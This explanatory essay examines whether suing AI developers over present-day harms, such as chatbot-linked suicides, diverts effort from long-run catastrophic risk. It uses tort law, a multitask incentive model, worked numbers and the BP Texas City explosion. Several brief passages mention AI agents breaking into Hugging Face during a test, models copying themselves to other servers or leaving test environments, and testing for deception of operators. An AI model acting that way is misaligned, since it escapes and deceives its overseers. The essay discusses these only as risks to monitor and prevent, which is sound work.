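# Does holding AI developers liable for present-day harms divert attention from long-run AI risks?

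## What the claim says and where it came from

Companies that design and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly face lawsuits over harm those systems have done. In the United States, families have sued chatbot companies after children who had long exchanges with a chatbot died by suicide. Such cases concern present-day harm, meaning harm that has already happened to identifiable people or organisations.

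A different worry concerns harms that no one can sue over yet. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of systems that might outwit financial markets and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes their statement that the long-term question would be whether anyone could control AI at all. Loss of control is an example of long-run risk, the chance of future harm, sudden or gradual, from more capable or more widely used AI systems. Catastrophic risk is the part of long-run risk that concerns mass death, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale.

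The diversion claim holds that making developers liable for present-day harms reduces the attention or effort that goes to long-run AI risks. Developer liability here means that those who design or train an AI system have a legal duty to pay for or stop harm it causes. The reasoning is that an engineer who spends the year keeping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm does not spend that year testing whether the next model could escape its operators' control.

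A better-known argument makes the reverse claim, that talk of long-run AI risks draws attention away from accountability for present-day harms. Most of the published dispute concerns this reverse claim. The two claims are easy to confuse because people on both sides use the word "distraction".

### The law in outline

Most of the legal duties at issue come from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress how broad tort law is in the United States, where a company by default owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract.

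Different ways a cyclist might be injured illustrate the main forms of liability. If a driver runs a red light and hits the cyclist, the driver is liable in negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. If the driver did everything right but the brakes failed because of a defect, the cyclist could turn to product liability, which falls on makers and sellers for injuries from defective products. If a store of explosives in a built-up area blew up as the cyclist passed, courts may apply strict liability, under which the owner pays even after taking all reasonable care. Courts reserve this treatment for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, rarely add to the list.

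In practice, the categories of liability overlap. Product liability is known for being strict, but Choi (2024) observes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts now decide most product liability cases by asking what was reasonable. In 2024 it was also unsettled whether an AI system counts as a "product".

Choi also points out that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence, because there is no injury. Similarly, a developer that takes a risk with a dangerous model and injures nobody owes no damages, even if it made a catastrophe more likely. This feature of tort law gives the diversion claim much of its initial plausibility. If lawsuits set a company's priorities, one might expect it to focus on the injuries that people can already prove.

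That inference is hasty, because the prospect of a lawsuit can change behaviour before anyone is hurt, and some of the injuries people can sue over are small versions of the feared catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test of its abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The owners would have an ordinary negligence claim for property damage, and they would have to prove that the company was careless in containing the worm. People who fear loss of control worry about the same kind of failure.

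### Developers, deployers and users

Several parties may be involved when a model contributes to an injury. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on another firm's model, the firm that trained the model is a developer, the hospital is a deployer, and the physician who relies on the tool is a user. Each can be careless in a different way. The developer might design or test the model poorly, for example, and the physician might trust a result that called for a second look. Choi adds that a developer has a better defence if somebody else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. He finds it a much weaker defence to say that the model was an independent actor that broke the chain of responsibility.

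One company can also be both the developer and the operator of an AI system. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that OpenAI had created the agents and was running them in a test. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in early October that sets separate conditions for developers and operators of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

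The diversion claim is mainly about developers. Unlike a hospital that pays damages for a misdiagnosis, a company that trains the most advanced models may well have a research programme on loss of control that it could neglect.

### What could be diverted, and in which direction

"Attention or effort" covers at least four things. The first is a company's safety effort, which consists of staff, money and computing time. The second is the reach of the law, since judges and scholars work out rules for the cases in front of them, and those rules may or may not extend to larger harms. The third is the public's concerns, which may or may not compete. The fourth is lawmakers' limited number of hearings, staff hours and votes. A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, voters could worry about present and long-run harms at once while a legislature still passes only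 one AI bill a year.

For each of them, liability for present-day harms could hinder the management of long-run risk, help it, or make no difference. It would hinder it by moving people or money away from long-run work, or by rewarding precautions that look good in court but do little else. It would make no difference if, say, a company settled its chatbot cases out of its legal budget, added an age check, and left its other safety work unchanged. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that it helps, though their essay is about regulation in general, with tort liability as one instrument. They argue that once a first set of AI rules exists, lawmakers can amend it to meet new dangers instead of starting from nothing. They also point out that some precautions address both present-day harms and long-run risks. Red teaming,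 in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can catch toxic output and also reveal how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. They suggest that liability for accidents with self-driving cars can instil a broader habit of careful testing.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Tokson and colleagues support them with examples and political judgement, not measurements of what companies or legislatures did. The red-teaming example also holds for only some harms, since testing a model for toxic output overlaps with testing it for dangerous knowledge, but checking a user's age does not.

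Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as a reduction in work on long-run risk. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, 50 of whom work on long-run risk. After a wave of lawsuits, it hires 60 more, all to work on present-day harms. The share of staff working on long-run risk falls from 50% to about 31%, but their number stays at 50. On a natural reading, this is not diversion, because the claim is about the amount of effort rather than its share of the total. A critic might reply that without the lawsuits, some of the 60 would have worked on long-run risk. That may be true, but staff counts from before and after the lawsuits can't show what the company would otherwise have done.

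### The split between near-term and long-term AI ethics

People were arguing about distraction well before the chatbot lawsuits. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists wanted it to go to the radically transformative AI that might come later. Baum traced the futurists back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. When the field's early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and some feared they would lose respectability if they talked about anything more ambitious.

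The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide attention to the futurists and provoked a backlash. Baum's representative example is a 2016 opinion piece by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant discrimination, including racial bias in software that courts used to assess criminal defendants. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

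Baum thought the quarrel wasted energy and looked for work that both sides could support. His writing on policy anticipates the view that liability helps address long-run risks. He wrote that near-term legal questions had already led legal scholars to learn how AI works, and that near-term policy would create government posts for people with technical training. He expected both the scholars' knowledge and the posts to be useful later.

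The same paper also contains material for the opposite view. Baum noted that the public and political leaders favour near-term issues, so much that economic growth commonly takes priority over global warming. In nanotechnology, a mainstream majority had pressed for attention and funding for existing work at the expense of long-term work. Baum concluded that people with long-term concerns would often do well to emphasise near-term AI, because they would find an audience for it. Someone who fears diversion could read the same facts as a warning that this audience will never move on to long-term risks. Neither climate policy nor nanotechnology shows what happens with AI liability, but together they show that the fear has some basis.

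Other attempts at reconciliation followed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of issues are connected, because policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. This is probably right, but the effect could be good or bad. For example, a liability rule from an early chatbot case could help or hinder a court in a much graver one. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for when people agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Developer liability seems like a candidate, since one person may want it for the sake of grieving parents and another for the sake of AI containment.

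Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the distinction between near- and long-term itself. For liability, at least, whether a harm has happened matters more than which of those categories it belongs to. A court can award damages after a very advanced system injures someone, but a catastrophe that might happen next year is still only a risk.

### The reverse claim since 2023

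The dispute grew much louder in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for systems to mark synthetic media.

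Their reply makes two complaints. The first is that a fantasised apocalypse takes attention that existing harms should have. The second is that talk of "powerful digital minds" credits machines with agency that belongs to people, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted builders to answer for what their products put out, so this early statement of the reverse claim already included a demand for something close to developer liability.

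Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the same objections returned. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected several in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, for example, argued that research funding and attention are limited, so people must choose their worries with care. Sætra and Danaher answered by pointing to ordinary risk management, in which an organisation rates each risk by likelihood and impact and responds in proportion. In their example, a chemical company can prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that threaten its whole way of operating.

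The example fits a company with one board better than a society in which courts, legislators and newspapers each set their own priorities. Sætra and Danaher granted that giving extinction too much weight is a problem if scientific, public or regulatory attention is scarce, but they left open whether such attention is scarce.

Some people who make the reverse claim do not think that returning attention to the present means neglecting long-run risk. An essay in Noema, written in response to the extinction statement, warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It also suggested that work on these present concerns could help counter the longer-term danger. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also say they take long-term risks seriously, while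 calling for a debate about accountability in place of "longtermist abstractions". Both positions are compatible with the view that accountability helps with long-run risk.

Senator Hawley made the bluntest recent version of the reverse claim at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026. Executives of several AI companies had already warned of an existential threat and called for regulation. MeriTalk reported that Hawley wanted to discuss how to hold the makers to account instead of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He took no position on whether the threat was real. He objected that companies were describing their products as out of control while avoiding responsibility for the damage. He also objected that they were backing measures that he believed would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help write their own rules.

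This complaint is mostly about blame and has little to do with attention. Hawley doesn't seem to think the two subjects compete for his time. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that he also sponsors a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. When he opened an inquiry into OpenAI that September, he drew on public warnings from AI researchers, one of whom put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In that instance, warnings about extinction prompted a question about liability. Kapko, a reporter at CyberScoop, relates that Hawley ended up asking in his letter who is liable when AI goes rogue.

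### Why one claim does not settle the other

The diversion claim is that a legal duty to pay for present harms reduces work on dangers that have not yet appeared. An experiment in which people read headlines about extinction and then rate their worry about bias or lost jobs tests only the reverse claim, that warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. Even if the warnings leave that concern intact, liability could still reduce long-run work.

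If Baum is right that people favour near-term issues anyway, those issues should be hard to displace and long-run ones easy, so the two effects would also differ in size. The diversion claim could therefore be true even if the reverse claim is false. Both could also be true, if attention is scarce enough, or both could be false. Evidence that attention is not scarce would count against both claims, but not against the complaint about blame, because a company can use talk of doom as an excuse however much attention is available.

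Few named authors defend the full claim that holding developers liable for present-day harms leads to neglect of long-run risks. Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, comes closest. In *Big tech has distracted world from existential risk of AI*, a Guardian report of May 2024, he argued that international discussions of AI regulation had moved from catastrophic risks to a broader idea of safety, and that this was no accident. Brookings describes a similar move at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. But Tegmark blamed industry lobbying, not lawsuits, and companies that lobby against regulation have no obvious wish to pay damages instead. His argument supports the idea that broader concerns can displace catastrophic ones, but not that liability causes this.

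In online discussions, some people who work on extinction risk make a looser version of the claim. They complain that efforts to fix the faults of current models take talent and funding away from long-run risks, but they rarely mention the courts. The most specific part of the diversion claim comes from writers who favour liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law may lead a company to reduce its exposure to lawsuits instead of the actual risk. For example, a company might avoid investigating what its models could do, for fear that the record would help a future plaintiff. They present this as a defect for legislatures to fix, not as a reason to spare developers from liability.

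## How liability changes what a developer spends on safety

A company that faces lawsuits over its chatbot has a reason to spend more on protecting users. That money might come out of its work on long-run risks. Economists worked out the general form of this problem decades ago, mostly with employees in mind.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their main examples is the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and gave her pupils the test answers.

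In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure with some error, and thinking skills, which no test measures. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each point of measured performance. The teacher works on basic skills until the fatigue and lost time from a little more effort would outweigh the bonus it would earn. Teaching pupils to think earns nothing extra, so the teacher does only as much of it as they would anyway. That may still be a fair amount, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point.

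If the school raises the bonus, the effect on thinking skills depends on how the two kinds of effort interact in C, the total burden of the teacher's effort. C12 is the amount by which an extra hour on basic skills makes the next hour on thinking skills harder, and C22 is the amount by which an extra hour on thinking skills does so. For every hour that the bonus adds to basic skills, effort on thinking skills falls by C12/C22 hours. If both kinds of teaching compete for the same evenings, C12 is positive and the teacher spends less time on thinking skills. If they don't interact, C12 is zero and that time doesn't change. If pupils who know the basics are easier to teach to think, C12 is negative and the teacher spends more time on both. Similarly, liability for present-day harms could reduce a developer's work on long-run risks, leave it unchanged or increase it.

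A sensible school takes the side effect into account. If an extra hour of basic skills is worth B1 to the school and an extra hour of thinking skills is worth B2, each hour that the bonus buys has a net value of B1 − B2 × C12/C22. The best bonus gets smaller as the two tasks compete more. It can be negative, in which case the school would do best to discourage a kind of teaching it values.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example of this, in which a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to the owner. For a flat fee, the builder is willing to divide the hours however the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder puts every hour into finishing on time. The owner should therefore pay a flat fee. This result depends on the strong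 assumptions that the builder can move effort freely between the tasks and gets nothing from careful work.

Applied to developer liability, the model treats the public as the employer, the developer as the employee, and the damages that the developer avoids as the bonus. Injured users can often show that they were hurt, but nobody can directly observe how much a developer has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. On the builder's assumptions, the public should penalize developers only lightly for injuring users, so that developers don't neglect the risk of catastrophe.

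Lowering damages to protect work on long-run risks would put the diversion claim into practice, but there are good reasons not to. Unlike a bonus, damages compensate injured people, so lowering them leaves victims worse off whatever happens to the developer's priorities. The public can also make the neglected task easier to measure, for example by requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders check the results. Developers also have some motive of their own to avoid a catastrophe, if only because it could destroy the company.

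Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, because then a strong reward for the first worker can't distract the second. A developer can copy this by keeping user safety and catastrophic risk in separate teams. But executives still divide money and computing time between the teams, so the separation protects the catastrophic-risk team only if its budget is hard to divert.

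### A worked example

An invented developer makes the possibilities easier to compare. It spends x on preventing harm to users and y on preventing catastrophe, both in millions of dollars. It expects to lose a/x from harm to users and b/y from catastrophe, so doubling the spending on either problem halves the expected loss from it. The numbers a and b measure how much the developer stands to lose from each. It chooses x and y to make the total of its losses and its spending as small as possible:

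a/x + b/y + x + y

An extra dollar spent on users reduces the expected loss by about a/x² dollars. The developer keeps spending until that reduction falls to one dollar, which happens when x is the square root of a. If a and b both start at 100, x is 10, y is 10 by the same reasoning, and total spending is 20.

Then families start to sue, and a rises to 900. The developer has as much to lose from a catastrophe as before, so b is still 100.

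If the safety budget is fixed at 20, the developer shifts spending until an extra dollar reduces expected loss equally in either use. At that point 900/x² equals 100/y², so x is three times y, giving x = 15 and y = 5. The expected loss from catastrophe doubles, from 10 to 20. This is hindrance, even though nobody at the company cares less about catastrophe than before.

If the budget can grow, the developer spends more on users and the same amount on catastrophe. The best x rises to the square root of 900, or 30, while the best y stays at 10. Liability is therefore neutral, even though catastrophe's share of the budget halves.

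Now suppose that half of each unit of x also guards against catastrophe, because some of the work serves both purposes. The expected loss from catastrophe becomes b/(y + x/2), where y + x/2 is the total protection against it. Before the lawsuits, the developer chooses x of about 14.1 and y of about 2.9, for a total protection of 10. After the lawsuits, with a budget that can grow, it raises x to about 33.2 and cuts y to zero, which means closing its catastrophe team. Total protection against catastrophe still rises to about 16.6.

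| Situation | x (users) | y (catastrophe only) | Total protection against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, before lawsuits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No overlap, after, budget fixed at 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| No overlap, after, budget can grow | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Half overlap, before lawsuits | 14.1 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Half overlap, after, budget capped at 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Half overlap, after, budget can grow | 33.2 | 0 | 16.6 |

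Overlap can make up for a shortage of money, as the row with half overlap and a capped budget shows. The developer spends all 20 on protecting users, and half of that also counts as protection against catastrophe, which therefore stays at 10.

A small overlap doesn't have the same effect. If only a fifth of each unit of x guards against catastrophe, and the budget can grow, the developer cuts y from about 7.8 to about 3.3 after the lawsuits, and total protection stays at exactly 10. The developer already had as much protection as it wanted to pay for, so when its work for users provides more, it spends less on y. With these numbers, the overlap has to exceed about 28% before protection rises at all. Showing that some safety work serves both purposes is therefore not enough to show that liability helps, because the overlap has to be large.

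Counting the staff of catastrophe teams would give the wrong answer in several of these cases. The count would fall even though protection is unchanged when overlap is small, and it would fall to zero even though protection is much better when overlap is large.

### What decides between the cases

The largest developers can raise a great deal of money to expand their safety budgets, but safety work also needs skilled people and computing capacity. Few people know how to test whether a model would deceive its operators, and training more of them takes time. The tests also use computing capacity that the company wants for training models and serving customers. A company can quickly pay for a new content filter and still have the same senior researchers dividing their time between the filter and their other work.

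Liability may also divert attention from long-run risks only temporarily. In the month after a lawsuit, a company is limited to its existing staff, so the fixed budget is the better description. A year later, it may have hired more people. Even a temporary diversion would be a problem if the company released a dangerous model during that year.

How much work on present-day harms overlaps with work on long-run risks depends on the harm. Containing an agent that has broken into another company's computers probably has more in common with work on loss of control than keeping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm does.

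The developer's expected stake in a catastrophe is b. When the budget can grow and there is no overlap, y equals the square root of b, regardless of a. A developer that counts on bankruptcy to limit its losses will have a lower b, so it will spend less on preventing catastrophe whether or not users sue.

The example assumes that the developer knows b. In practice executives have to guess, and smaller harms can influence their guess. A lawsuit over a chatbot might convince them that their models are less predictable than they thought. If they increased their estimate of b from 100 to 144, they would raise y from 10 to 12. But a company that had worked hard on user safety and watched complaints fall might conclude that its models were safe in general. If it lowered its estimate to 25, it would cut y to 5, the same level as under the fixed budget, even though it had plenty of money. A similar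 mistake happened in the oil industry.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a disposal system from the 1950s that had no flare to burn off vapour. It shot out of a stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

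Engineers in the industry distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which hurt one or two people at a time and happen often enough to track. Process safety covers fires, explosions and chemical releases. A plant can go years without an explosion while becoming more dangerous.

BP measured and rewarded personal safety. In the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, cost-cutting accounted for half of the bonus and safety for a tenth, and the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries. In BP's version of that rate, a death counted the same as an injury. The refinery also ran a programme in which employees watched each other at work and reported unsafe behaviour. They filed 48,000 observations in 2004, but the programme didn't usually cover process safety.

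By July 2004, BP's Texas City refinery could report its best injury rate ever. But leaks, spills and other losses of containment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three major accidents that year killed three workers. A BP vice-president later told investigators that executives had considered stepping in but held back because the injury rate was improving.

A separate inquiry by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined the company's safety management as a whole and reached the same conclusion about BP's other American refineries. Its central finding, quoted by Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal, was that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. John Mogford, who led BP's own investigation, told the panel that within BP "safety" had come to mean personal safety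 more than the management of major risks.

A change in the refinery's bonus formula comes close to a test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Until 2003, the formula included the share of repairs and other actions from process-safety reviews that the refinery completed on time. BP then dropped that measure but kept the injury rate. The share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, below the target of 90%. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the change in the bonus.

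This matches the model's prediction, but it is a single before-and-after comparison at one plant. The 95% completion rate may also overstate how much safety work was done in the earlier period. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that people at the refinery often checked off safety steps they had not carried out, and a bonus for completed items gives them another reason to do so. In the same year that the completion rate was 95%, a new site director found the refinery's equipment and infrastructure "in complete decline".

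The equipment had declined mainly for lack of money. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After the merger, BP aimed to cut costs by another 25%, and it proposed a further 25% cut for 2005. The board put cost-cutting first among its organisational findings. A refinery that made the same cuts but ignored its injury rate would also have been dangerous.

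The investigators found that executives who saw one kind of harm decline wrongly believed that the other was under control. They did not document money moving from process safety to the prevention of falls. The executives' error corresponds to the mistaken estimate of b in the worked example, which is a different mechanism from the fixed budget. A larger budget is less likely to fix it, because a company that believes it is safe won't spend the extra money on the problem.

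Some people at BP saw the difference between preventing injuries and preventing major accidents, but their knowledge had little effect on what executives did. After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three of the company's process-safety engineers, one of them from Texas City, published an article explaining that days lost to injury are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. According to the Baker Panel, BP noticed in 2003 that it was making progress on injuries but not on leaks, and created a senior engineering post in response. Surveys at Texas City found workers who thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" to see the danger of a catastrophe.

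The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of its most serious kind at the refinery and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had ever issued.

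### How far the comparison holds

Texas City supports the view that a company can get better at preventing small, frequent harms while a larger danger grows. It also shows that good results on the small harms can keep the people in charge from noticing the larger danger. An AI company could make the same error if it treated a fall in complaints about its chatbot as evidence that its next model would stay under control.

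But BP was responding to bonuses and injury statistics, and its low injury rate led executives to believe that things were going well. An AI company that is sued over a death learns that something has gone wrong. The risk of complacency comes later, when the company has settled its cases, added safeguards and seen the number of new claims fall.

The explosion was also much less novel than the catastrophes that people fear from AI. The same stack had released flammable material eight times before, and operators had overfilled the tower in most earlier start-ups. If BP had treated those releases as seriously as it treated injuries, it would have been working on the fault that killed people in 2005. In that respect, Texas City supports making companies answer for small harms that have the same causes as large ones, as long as the pressure doesn't just lead them to hide incidents.

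Loss of control over an AI system is harder to measure than process safety was at BP's refinery. The refinery had good indicators of process safety, such as the number of leaks and the share of safety equipment that engineers had tested on schedule. BP collected several of them but didn't act on them. There is much less agreement about what to count for loss of control. The multitask model implies that the temptation to concentrate on the measurable task is stronger when the other task is harder to measure, so an AI company could be more tempted to put user safety ahead of preventing loss of control than BP was to neglect process safety.

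The refinery industry shows that the problem can be reduced. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting, adopt new safety indicators and appoint a director with process safety expertise. BP created a central function for safety and operations, with its own auditors and a five-year budget. Twenty years after the explosion, the board saw significant advances across the industry, including in where companies place temporary buildings, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. But it took 15 deaths to bring about these reforms, and no one would want to wait for an AI catastrophe before making similar ones.

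### Shared and separate safety measures

The result of the worked example depended on how much of the spending to protect users also protects against catastrophe. For an AI developer, that share depends on which measures it adopts in response to lawsuits.

Incident monitoring for present-day harms can largely be used for long-run risks too. To find out that a chatbot is encouraging a user to harm himself, a company needs ways to detect worrying conversations, people to read the reports, and a process for escalating them to someone who can act. The same people and process can handle a report that a user is trying to make a weapon or that an agent has left its test environment. The detectors have to be different, because a filter trained on expressions of despair won't flag a request about pathogens.

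Texas City shows how monitoring smaller harms can fail to help prevent larger ones. The refinery recorded five of the eight earlier releases from the stack as environmental releases and never entered the other three in any database. It investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. A developer could repeat this mistake by recording every odd episode as a customer complaint. It would have reporting software that could help with both present-day harms and long-run risks, but nobody would check the reports for signs of a larger failure.

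Some spending on pre-release testing helps with both present-day harms and long-run risks. A company that tests for harm to users before every release needs staff, computing time, and a gap in the schedule between finishing a model and selling it. Once these are in place, it costs less to add a test for dangerous knowledge or for attempts to escape supervision, though designing that test takes different skills. If the gap is short and the new tests for user harm fill it, the two kinds of testing compete for time, as they would for money under a fixed budget.

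The power to delay a release is probably the most widely useful. An official who can stop a launch because the model gives dangerous advice to teenagers can also stop it because the model has tried to copy itself to another server. Most companies find delays expensive, and lawsuits over a rushed release could give whoever holds this power more influence.

A power that exists on paper helps only if someone uses it. The Texas City refinery required a safety review before each start-up, in which senior managers had to confirm that everyone without a job to do there had left the area. Nobody carried out any step of the review for the start-up in March 2005. It would have saved lives whatever the cause of the accident, because those who died were in or near trailers as close as 121 feet to the disposal system.

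Other measures, such as age checks, have almost no overlap with work on long-run risks. A biological-weapons evaluation, in which specialists test whether a model would really help someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, does nothing to protect a lonely teenager. The two kinds of work seldom compete for people, because engineers usually build the age checks and biologists usually run the weapons evaluations.

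This suggests a rough way to predict how a lawsuit or statute will affect work on long-run risks. If it leads a developer to monitor and test more and to delay releases, it should also help reduce those risks somewhat. If it leads only to a single product feature, it will probably have no effect on them. It is most likely to hinder the work when the remedy takes up the time of the few people who also work on catastrophic risks, such as the researchers who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour.

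### What companies changed after the 2025 lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and several more families sued in November. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September. In October it announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to change how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and for future models it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental-health emergencies. Bereaved parents had also sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. In October that company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats.

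Parental controls and the ban on younger users are separate measures. The new tests are closer to shared measures because they are part of the routine testing of every new model, though adding a test is a smaller step than promising to hold back a model that does badly on it. The mental-health experts were mostly outsiders whom nobody would have asked to work on cyberattacks or loss of control, so their work took little away from catastrophic-risk work. The engineers who retrained the model have skills that are in demand for both kinds of work, so their time may have come at the expense of catastrophic-risk work.

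It is also hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and the press had covered the deaths widely. A company under such pressure might have introduced parental controls even if nobody had been able to sue.

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the function that deals with severe risks from its most advanced models. Announcing the vacancy, chief executive Sam Altman mentioned both the models' effects on mental health and their growing skill at finding security flaws. Concern about users may have helped work on catastrophic risk by giving OpenAI a reason to fill a senior post that also covers it, but it could equally hinder that work by giving the person in the post one more urgent problem to deal with.

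None of these announcements shows whether the lawsuits reduced or increased work on catastrophic risk. They describe new features and tests, but not how many people or how much computing time the company took from other projects to produce them. A developer could make the same announcements in any of the three versions of the worked example. To tell which version applies, one would need to know how many hours a developer's specialists spent on loss of control and dangerous capabilities before and after the suits, and how that number changed at developers that faced no suit over a suicide.

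## Harms too large for a developer to pay for

A developer could keep all its specialists on catastrophic risk throughout a wave of lawsuits and still spend too little on that risk. In the worked example, the developer's spending on preventing a catastrophe depended on b, the amount it stood to lose from one. That amount can't exceed what the company has.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effects of this ceiling in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Suppose a driver who owns $20,000 causes an injury worth $1 million. A court can award the full $1 million, but the driver knows before he sets out that he will lose only $20,000. Shavell showed that such people have too little reason to take care or limit the risky activity. They also have too little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would pay for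 losses that otherwise fall on somebody else.

### A developer worth $100 billion

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year.

An engineer then proposes a safety measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. It would save society $5 billion a year in expected losses, but it would save the developer only $50 million. If the developer considers only damages, it will reject the measure, along with any other that has the same effect and costs more than $50 million a year.

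Richer developers have more to lose. Investors valued Anthropic, a leading developer, at around $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The table shows the invented risk for companies of different sizes.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss per year | Saving from the $1 billion measure |
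|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $100 million | $0.1 million | $0.05 million |
| Developer in the example | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Developer as valuable as Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Society | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

A developer would have to be worth $2 trillion to break even on buying the measure, more than even Anthropic is worth.

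These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, if courts regarded the $1 billion measure as part of reasonable care, adopting it would spare the developer its whole expected loss rather than half of it. That saving is only $0.1 billion for the $100 billion company, but for the $1.5 trillion company it is $1.5 billion, enough to justify the measure. The advantage disappears if courts don't expect developers to adopt the measure, and they may well not expect a new and costly one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, predicts that courts will ask only whether a company followed well-established safety practices.

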